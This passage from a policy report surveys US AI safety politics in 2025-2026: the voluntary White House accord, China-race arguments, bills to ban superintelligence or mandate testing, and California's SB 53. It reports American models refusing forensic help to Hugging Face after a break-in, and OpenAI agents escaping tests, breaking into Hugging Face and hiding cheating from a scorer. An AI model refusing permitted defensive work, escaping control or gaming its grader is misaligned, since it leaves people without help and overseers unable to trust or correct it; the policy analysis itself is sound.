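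The accord is a weak restraint. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that it sets no consequences for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but courts enforce a constitution. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, objected that companies can "define what counts as safety". The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different tests and both claim success.

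The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* gives the most favourable reading of the accord. Cato argued that because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish one that broke them. Companies could choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any, and if something went wrong, the audits would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato still wanted to know when the government may intervene and with what tools, which the accord does not specify.

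The trade commission could probably act against a company that promised an auditor and never hired one. It would have a much harder time proving that a company's controls were not "robust", because nobody has defined what counts as robust.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

An opponent can share all of Coxon's fears and still reject a pause. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers could carry on. Powerful systems would still arrive, perhaps a little later, and would belong to a government that American voters cannot remove. Americans would have given up their influence over how the technology develops without becoming any safer from it.

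Vance made part of this case in Paris. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he told other governments to be wary of cheap technology from authoritarian states, an apparent reference to China. He was more direct in a New York Times interview that May, when he asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not.

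Trump sums up the argument as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS". He claimed in September that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI. But China has required companies to submit public chatbots to a security assessment since 2023, although the assessment mostly covers what the chatbots may say. Johnson similarly argued that America would lose its "edge" under a moratorium. He said companies that want to slow down should do so by themselves, but their main difficulty is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, just as a country does.

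More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies made that point in the statement Sanders cited. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reason that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and that nobody has the tools to slow down together, so the United States should support an effort to develop them. The signatories accept the premise of the China argument but conclude that America should negotiate. They agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

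The China argument can also support the warning it is meant to answer. Tokuda asked in 2025 what would happen if Beijing lost control of its own system, which could harm Americans even if the United States were ahead. Chinese developers who felt they were falling behind would also have more reason to cut corners. A supporter of the race might reply that the leading country has time to be careful, but this is true only if it is willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Neither Trump nor Johnson has said when he would do so.

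Trump's own officials have acted as though AI accidents in either country matter to both. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to use talks with China in November to work out how the two countries could warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. In September, he and a Chinese vice premier had discussed an emergency channel for serious incidents, but it was not yet operating. But days before the November talks, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners would cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings".

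### Five Democrats worry about the lead

On August 4, 2026, five Democratic senators used the competition with China to argue for regulation. They were Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Chris Coons of Delaware, Mark Kelly of Arizona and Adam Schiff of California. Their letter to the administration, which Warner's office released as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), begins with the importance of keeping America's lead, then cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the government to act.

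The senators complained that the government was restricting models unpredictably. The June order against Anthropic's two models applied only to foreign nationals, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours, it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the last restrictions on June 30, after 18 days of private negotiation. The senators argued that customers who can lose a product overnight for undisclosed reasons will look for one they can depend on, which may be Chinese.

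They offered two pieces of evidence. The first was that shares in a Chinese AI laboratory had roughly doubled after the suspension, which shows that investors expected the laboratory to benefit, but not that any customer had switched. The second, which is stronger, was that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model while responding to the break-in, because American models kept refusing to help with the forensic work. A safeguard against misuse had hindered a company defending itself against escaped agents, so even people who worry about both dangers have to choose carefully which safeguards to demand.

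The senators wanted Congress to write clear public rules to address criminal misuse and misaligned models. They shared Johnson's premise about China but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His argument works best against a moratorium, which would stop American companies. It is much weaker against a safety test, which takes a company some time but might also give customers a reason to trust its product.

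Some Republicans who want to build AI quickly also acknowledge its dangers. Axios' *AI's revolution comes with risks, Sen. McCormick says* (April 2026) reports that Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, who brought Trump to Pittsburgh in 2025 for a summit on AI and energy investment, sees risks in the technology. Acknowledging risks commits a senator to very little, but it is more than Trump was willing to do in September.

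### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Critics on the left and some researchers argue instead that politicians who talk about extinction neglect the people AI is already hurting, such as those arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match or workers replaced by software.

Few elected officials put it that bluntly. Kamala Harris came close in November 2023 when, as vice president, she spoke in London on the opening day of the Bletchley summit. She described AI-made bioweapons as an existential threat, then asked whether it was not also existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm removed him from his health plan, or for a family when biased facial recognition sent a young father to prison. She wanted governments to address the whole range of dangers, with more attention to present harms but without dismissing future ones. However, using "existential" for a cancelled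 health plan makes it harder to distinguish such harms from threats to humanity's survival.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a degree in AI, told the New York Times that year that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the main dangers would not come from evil robots with lasers for eyes. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was by then speaking for Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

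Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. Together the premises imply that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, so a critic of the argument has to dispute one of them. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

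Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than warnings of extinction, and investors' money could also pay for work on present problems.

AI executives are also prominent in the debate, but powerful industries have long dominated discussions about their own regulation. Tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they don't think talk of extinction gives those executives their influence.

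They found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. Frightening the public about future AI would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters tend to ask for more of it.

Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

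The second premise is also doubtful, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. A rule made for a present harm may help with a future one. Swoboda and colleagues do allow for some trade-offs. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, might do nothing to stop a machine from seeking power. But they conclude that the evidence for a general distraction is thin. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risks, so he has a stake in the answer.)

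The White House accord is a better example for the critics than their own, which come from 2023 and 2024. Six companies promised to regulate themselves, and the accord listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack as dangers, but not discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs. That looks very much like the second and third effects. It is less clear that warnings of extinction caused the omission, because Trump had opposed most AI regulation long before September. In December 2025 he had already signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025), an order directed against state AI laws, including ones about present harms.

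The critics have a stronger argument about Congress's time, because public concern can grow to cover two problems but a legislature's working days are limited. In September John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no AI proposal that would get a vote in the time available and pointed to other priorities. If Congress has time for only one AI bill, its subject matters a great deal. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms.

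### The parties don't divide neatly

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican about to retire from the Senate, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but largely agreed with him that the industry should act first. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Tillis wanted the industry to start something like a Manhattan Project to work out its own rules, with consequences for companies that broke them. Congress could then write some of those rules into law.

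Hawley praised the administration for testing some models informally, but he and Blumenthal wanted a law to ensure that the testing continued and covered loss of control. Moran was still working with Lieu on a kill switch. Obernolte, who had once reassured colleagues about robots, was sponsoring a bill with Trahan that would make large developers explain whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk. Even John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was drafting an AI bill with Klobuchar, although he wasn't sure it would advance.

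Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Maria Cantwell of Washington opposed letting the industry do as it wants and called for independent testing. Some of her colleagues disliked the Obernolte and Trahan bill because it would override state laws. Kelly signed the August letter about protecting America's lead, and by late November he was comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

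## What the bills in Congress would do

The bills of 2025 and 2026 show more exactly than the speeches what each politician fears, because a bill's drafters have to settle details that a speech can leave out: which systems the bill covers, what their makers must do and who will punish them if they don't. Sanders talks about machines that nobody could control, and he wants to ban them. Hawley and Blumenthal think Congress knows too little about the danger, so they want the government to test AI models. Senators who worry about a terrorist ordering DNA have written a bill to regulate DNA orders.

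### Which systems Sanders and Casar would ban

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It applies to AI systems themselves. Sanders's cruder bill from March would have imposed a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Companies could still have trained larger models in the data centres they already had.

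The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from September 3, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, the definition required AI to exceed human performance across most domains, according to a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks, and the later version adds any system capable of destroying humanity.

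The change from "match" to "exceed" matters because a system that matches people is roughly what researchers call AGI. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and Axios reported that Greg Brockman thought Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the first definition, the proposed ban might have applied to Astra.

Another clause of the bill removes much of that leeway by prohibiting any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, counts six such traits in the text. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even for internal use at a company. The traits include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI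 research and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Existing models probably have some of these traits. The sponsors wrote in their press release that AI can already hack past restrictions and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that, if the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw what the leading companies make today. Reason cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but a system could also meet the clause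 by automating the research, at any speed.

On a more lenient reading, a company might be able to fix a model instead of destroying it, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That could work for some capabilities, but it is hard to see how it would work for AI research, because a model that is good at programming is useful to programmers who build AI.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. That is true of small, specialised systems with none of the listed traits, but the clause might go well beyond a pause for the leading chatbots. Londoño complained that farmers and public services would lose the benefits of AI. That would be a reasonable objection to this bill, though it was a poor answer to Sanders's August letter.

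### The clause on weapons

The bill is mostly about loss of control, but its weapons trait also covers misuse. Casar said the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as "the capacity to develop biochemical weapons".

The bills' effect would depend heavily on how a regulator measured uplift. In the experiments with beginners, chatbots helped far more with computer work than with laboratory work. Designing a weapon is closer to computer work, so a model might fail a test of uplift in design even if a beginner still couldn't make anything dangerous with it.

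The regulator would also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 suggests that the strongest models of 2026 would fail with their safeguards off. With the safeguards on, the test would mainly measure how hard they are to get around. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download can't rely on safeguards, because users can remove them.

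Banning the capability would not stop an attacker who already had the knowledge, as the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters did. None of the five measures in the sponsors' summary concerns the companies that sell DNA.

### The pause, the department and the penalties

The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by the amount of computation used to train it. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took about twice that many, so the pause would cover any new model trained with as much computation as GPT-4.

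The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies could do little to meet either condition, but President Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, could do a great deal because he would nominate the department's head. He could end the pause by hiring quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving jobs vacant.

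After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Reviewing plans before development makes sense if the fear is loss of control, because a system can do harm while it is still being tested. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a regulator who reviewed only finished products would have been too late to prevent it. A terrorist, by contrast, usually can't use a model until a company releases it or somebody steals it.

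Scientists would advise the department, which would monitor frontier models throughout their existence and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If Sanders is right about what a superintelligence could do, officials might be unable to destroy one.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced, permanent dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Developers can't fully predict a model's abilities before training it, so almost anyone who trained a large model would know that it might have a forbidden trait.

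Sanders and Casar might reply that executives ought to be nervous before they start, but safety researchers would have reason to be nervous too. Some deliberately build deceptive models to learn how to detect them, as in the paper "Sleeper Agents". Without an exemption, a ban on possessing systems that can deceive humans could cover that work.

### How the sponsors justified the bill

Casar described superintelligence as "like an AI superweapon" in an NPR interview, WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). He said it would be smarter than humans, able to defy commands to shut down, and might be able to develop nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. In the September 23 press release, he distinguished more carefully between misuse and loss of control, warning of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue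 AI".

That combination is sounder than the one in Sanders's August letter. A ban on superintelligence would address both fears, because a system that nobody builds can't escape and a terrorist can't use it. It would not address the fear raised by the bacteriophage study, that someone could design pathogens with weaker tools.

Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". He told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and he called it "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where its technology may go next. Casar said in the September 3 release from Sanders's office that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck, and that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

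NPR host Leila Fadel asked what good an American law would do if it only told the government to pursue agreements with other countries. Casar pointed to the nonproliferation agreements of the Cold War. He also argued that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so American rules combined with export controls would slow both countries. His answer to the China objection is better than the one Sanders gave in August, but it is still partial, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models and also do their own research. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international deal.

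Some employees of the companies the sponsors want to restrain supported them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

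The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares much of this concern, did not endorse the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier in September, he had called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi.

### Hawley and Blumenthal would test first

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) before the incidents that made it look urgent. The bill dates from September 29, 2025, more than nine months before the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, the two senators said they wanted a law to make government testing permanent and have it cover loss of control, which is much the same as what their bill proposed.

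Their bill opens by describing AI as a source of opportunities and of significant risks to national security, public safety, civil liberties and jobs. A supporter need not share Sanders's view that AI is an existential threat. The Energy Department would run an evaluation programme to measure how likely serious AI incidents are, so that Congress could base its decisions on tests. The programme would extend the kind of measurement Titus wanted for bioweapons to AI in general.

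The Energy Department makes some sense as a choice because it oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. These laboratories have powerful computers and long experience keeping dangerous information secret.

Developers would have to take part in the government testing programme. LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists code, training data and model weights among the materials they might have to disclose. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Hawley complained that OpenAI's outside investigators lacked this kind of access to its model, which government testers would have had under the bill. The testers would also have to protect what they received, because a thief could copy the weights of several leading models from a single programme.

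Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a company that refused to cooperate would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter. Nobody would face prison for the kind of system they built. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, notes that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The threshold is also higher, at more than 10^26 operations according to CongressDocket, another tracking service. That is ten times the figure Sanders and Casar chose. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

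Blackburn has adopted the idea in her own AI framework. Her office's summary of the framework describes an Energy Department programme with the same name, which would collect data on incidents such as "loss-of-control" scenarios. The summary lists the programme just after sections on protecting children from social media and chatbots.

### The narrower bills

Lieu and Moran's bill to require a kill switch is the most literal response to the fear of a machine that nobody can turn off. It would not have solved OpenAI's main problem in July, which was noticing what its agents were doing. People need monitoring to know when to use a kill switch.

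Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their own bill, as Common Dreams reported. The act's name shows how quickly politicians outside the progressive left had adopted the language of loss of control. The same month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They cited agents that had escaped their test environments. Thirty-five members had written a letter about cyber and biological risks on May 13, before the break-in.

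Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a bill on September 29 that would temporarily ban recursive AI, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that he named both loss of control and misuse as reasons. He also wanted a new agency and auditors working inside AI companies. His ban is narrower than Sanders's because it targets one step on the path to superintelligence, the one Moran had worried about in 2025.

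Obernolte and Trahan's legislation would mostly require explanations from AI developers. In June they released a long discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), whose opening part deals with the governance of frontier AI. They were still working together on legislation in September, and their bill at that point would have required large developers to explain whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk. Such an explanation can be useful to a regulator who has the power to act on it, but on its own it leaves the decision with the company.

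Cotton and Klobuchar's bill would screen DNA orders to keep attackers from getting the material they need. Screening works whether or not the customer used a chatbot, so the senators don't need to define AI or predict its progress. The bill would not address an AI system that went wrong by itself, except by screening any DNA the system tried to order.

| Bill | Danger named | What triggers it | Main duty | Who would enforce it | Introduced |
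|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Loss of control, with misuse added | Superintelligence or a precursor trait; for the pause, 10^25 operations | Don't build it; pause advanced AI, then get a charter | New Department of AI | September 2026 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | A range of serious incidents | More than 10^26 operations | Submit to testing | Energy Department | September 2025 |
| Khanna | Loss of control and misuse | AI that improves itself | Stop temporarily and admit auditors | New agency | Announced September 2026 |
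| Cotton and Klobuchar | Engineered pathogens | An order for custom DNA | Screen the order and the customer | Federal government | February 2026 |

### Can a law define superintelligence?

Opponents can argue that Sanders and Casar want to send people to prison for building something nobody can define. Their main definition compares AI with "human" performance, which could mean that of an average adult or the best specialist. If the virology score of OpenAI's o3 counts, AI already exceeds nearly every human in one domain. Deciding what counts as "most" domains would also require a list of them. A system might qualify much sooner if half the list were office work than if half were crafts and sports.

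Laws often use vague words. Companies must avoid "unfair" practices and drivers must take "reasonable" care, and regulators and courts have worked out over many years what those words require. Sanders and Casar would give their new department a similar job. But courts demand more precision when the punishment is prison, because people are entitled to know in advance what counts as a crime. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court did not object to laws that require judges to assess the risk in a real case.

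By that reasoning, a ban on any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence looks vulnerable, since a judge would have to guess about a machine that doesn't exist. The listed traits are easier to defend because a laboratory can test existing models for them. But Reason found that the text uses "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, although Casar told reporters that the bill targets it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

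The other definition, a system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, is clear enough in principle but useless as a test, because nobody could safely find out whether a system met it. A regulator would have to rely on warning signs, which is the best argument for listing precursor traits.

Hawley and Blumenthal also need a definition. According to Legisletter, their programme would assess systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, work alone for long periods and might modify themselves to evade human control. This definition is no more precise than Sanders's, but the imprecision matters less because a company whose system met it would face an examination, and borderline systems are worth examining. Vagueness is therefore a much stronger objection to the ban than to writing superintelligence into law.

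### Does counting computation miss dangerous systems?

The advantage of a computing threshold is that a company can tell before training whether a model will cross it, without guessing what the model will be able to do. The objection is that a model can be dangerous without being big.

Multiplying the number of adjustable values a model uses for each piece of text by the number of pieces it learns from, and then by six, gives an estimate of the operations needed to train it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion values for each piece and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces. Its training therefore took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of Sanders's threshold and a thirtieth of Hawley's. Yet DeepSeek turned it into R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests in January 2025.

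Developers also get more out of the same computation each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a system that needed 10^26 operations today would need less than 10^25 in a little over two years, and would fall below Hawley's threshold by a factor of ten.

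The problem is clearer with biological tools. The scientists who designed the bacteriophages used models from the Evo family. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion adjustable values and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The same multiplication gives about 2.2 × 10^24, well below both thresholds. Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Trump rescinded the order, but Congress could set a similar threshold for biological models.

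Sanders and Casar's ban on precursor traits partly addresses this problem because it applies to models of any size. A small model that helped design a biological weapon would be illegal however little computation it took. But someone would have to discover that the model could do this, and a department that watched only large training runs would have no particular reason to examine a university's genome model.

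A computing threshold suits the fear of losing control fairly well, because Coxon and Hubinger worry about systems beyond today's best, and those will probably be expensive at first. It is a poor fit for the fear of engineered pathogens, where a check on DNA orders is more useful because it works whatever the size of the model.

### The next Congress

These bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass them first. The members elected in the November midterms would then have to reintroduce them. Sanders and Casar said their bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook the House and Senate.

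The majority party's leaders choose which bills get hearings and votes. Johnson, as Speaker, has preferred voluntary guardrails. Democratic leaders in either chamber could call a witness like Coxon to testify and hold votes that Republicans would rather avoid. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto any that passed both chambers. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, more than either party has held since the 1960s. So for at least the next two years, a law needs substantial Republican support, which favours bills that already have a Republican sponsor.

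Casar seems to have drawn the same conclusion. According to Reason, he proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress in an interview released on November 11. It would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and he thought some Republicans might support it. The bill would ban AI that builds better AI but drop the Cabinet department and the wider pause.

A shorter bill would need a better definition. AI already writes code and runs experiments for its developers, so Casar would have to specify how much of that work a person must still direct. Khanna's proposal has the same problem. Moran is an obvious Republican for either of them to approach because he also worries about such systems, but he probably wouldn't support a ban that covered every programmer who uses an AI assistant.

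## How states wrote catastrophe into law

By late 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk, which grew out of a California bill that failed. Members of Congress were still arguing about how to define the danger and which AI systems a law should cover.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage or mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and keep the ability to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed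 by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. Wiener called this reasonable because the big laboratories had already promised to test their models for catastrophic risks.

Some of the strongest opposition came from his own party in Washington. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, told him the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs. She and seven other California Democrats in the House then asked Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Ro Khanna, one of the eight, feared it would be ineffective and punish small businesses. Two years later he cited the risk of extinction to justify a temporary ban on self-improving AI, a far harsher measure than anything in SB 1047.

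California's legislators had also addressed the present harms that worried Lofgren. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computation. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that covered only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system, so a large model would face strict rules even for basic tasks.

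Newsom's point about small models holds for pathogens, since the genome models used to design the new bacteriophages fell well below the bill's threshold. But it is a strange reason to leave large models uncovered too. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto, saying in CalChamber (2024) that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Wiener answered that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as quoted in The Verge Today's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*.

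### What California counts as a catastrophe

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom's objection about small models therefore also applies to the new law, and the legislature conceded in its findings that such models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future. The bigger change was to developers' duties, which no longer include a shutdown requirement and are mostly about disclosure. The burden on industry seems to have mattered more to Newsom than the threshold, though he could point out that he had since received the expert report he wanted.

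AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

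- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first item is the warning about bioweapons, and the third is the warning about loss of control. The legislature had said in its findings that "there is concern" about both, and about hacking.

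The law's threshold of fifty casualties is low for a catastrophe, since one airliner crash can exceed it. The law covers extinction without mentioning it, because extinction would exceed the threshold. But a gradual loss of human power over the future might not count, because it might involve no single incident. A model that escaped and did nothing wouldn't count either, unless its escape created a foreseeable risk of harm on the required scale.

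SB 53 also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. Under the law, a chatbot that recites a textbook creates no catastrophic risk, even if its answer looks alarming. This exclusion is close to the question Titus had raised about uplift.

### What developers have to do

Since January 1, 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of it. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters for loss of control because a model can escape before its developer releases it. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

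Companies' safety promises were voluntary before SB 53, which makes it an offence for a company to break the ones it has published. But a company can still change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Under SB 53, a company that weakened its framework in the same way would only have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly qualify. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the break-in falls under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's agents did try to disguise their cheating, but mostly from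 an automatic scorer, and the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

The gap was deliberate. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limits some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares companies from reporting trivial mishaps, but it also means the state may not hear about a near miss, when a warning would be most useful.

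Advocates of stronger rules found other weaknesses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that officials would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether a company was complying.

When Newsom signed the law, neither he nor Wiener mentioned bioweapons or extinction. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) promised to "boost innovation and protect public safety" and to "enhance online safety", an odd aim for a law about mass casualties. Wiener spoke of "commonsense guardrails". According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, a coalition of technology and youth groups compared the law to the protections that children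 never got from social media. The Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025) did mention bioweapons. Its opening sentence describes a law meant to prevent people from building a bioweapon or shutting down a bank system. That is a fair account of the law's purpose, but SB 53 doesn't forbid a company to release a model that could help with either.

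### New York and Illinois copy the definition

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists then persuaded Governor Kathy Hochul's side to bring the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that companies needed uniform rules. Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, with amendments to follow.

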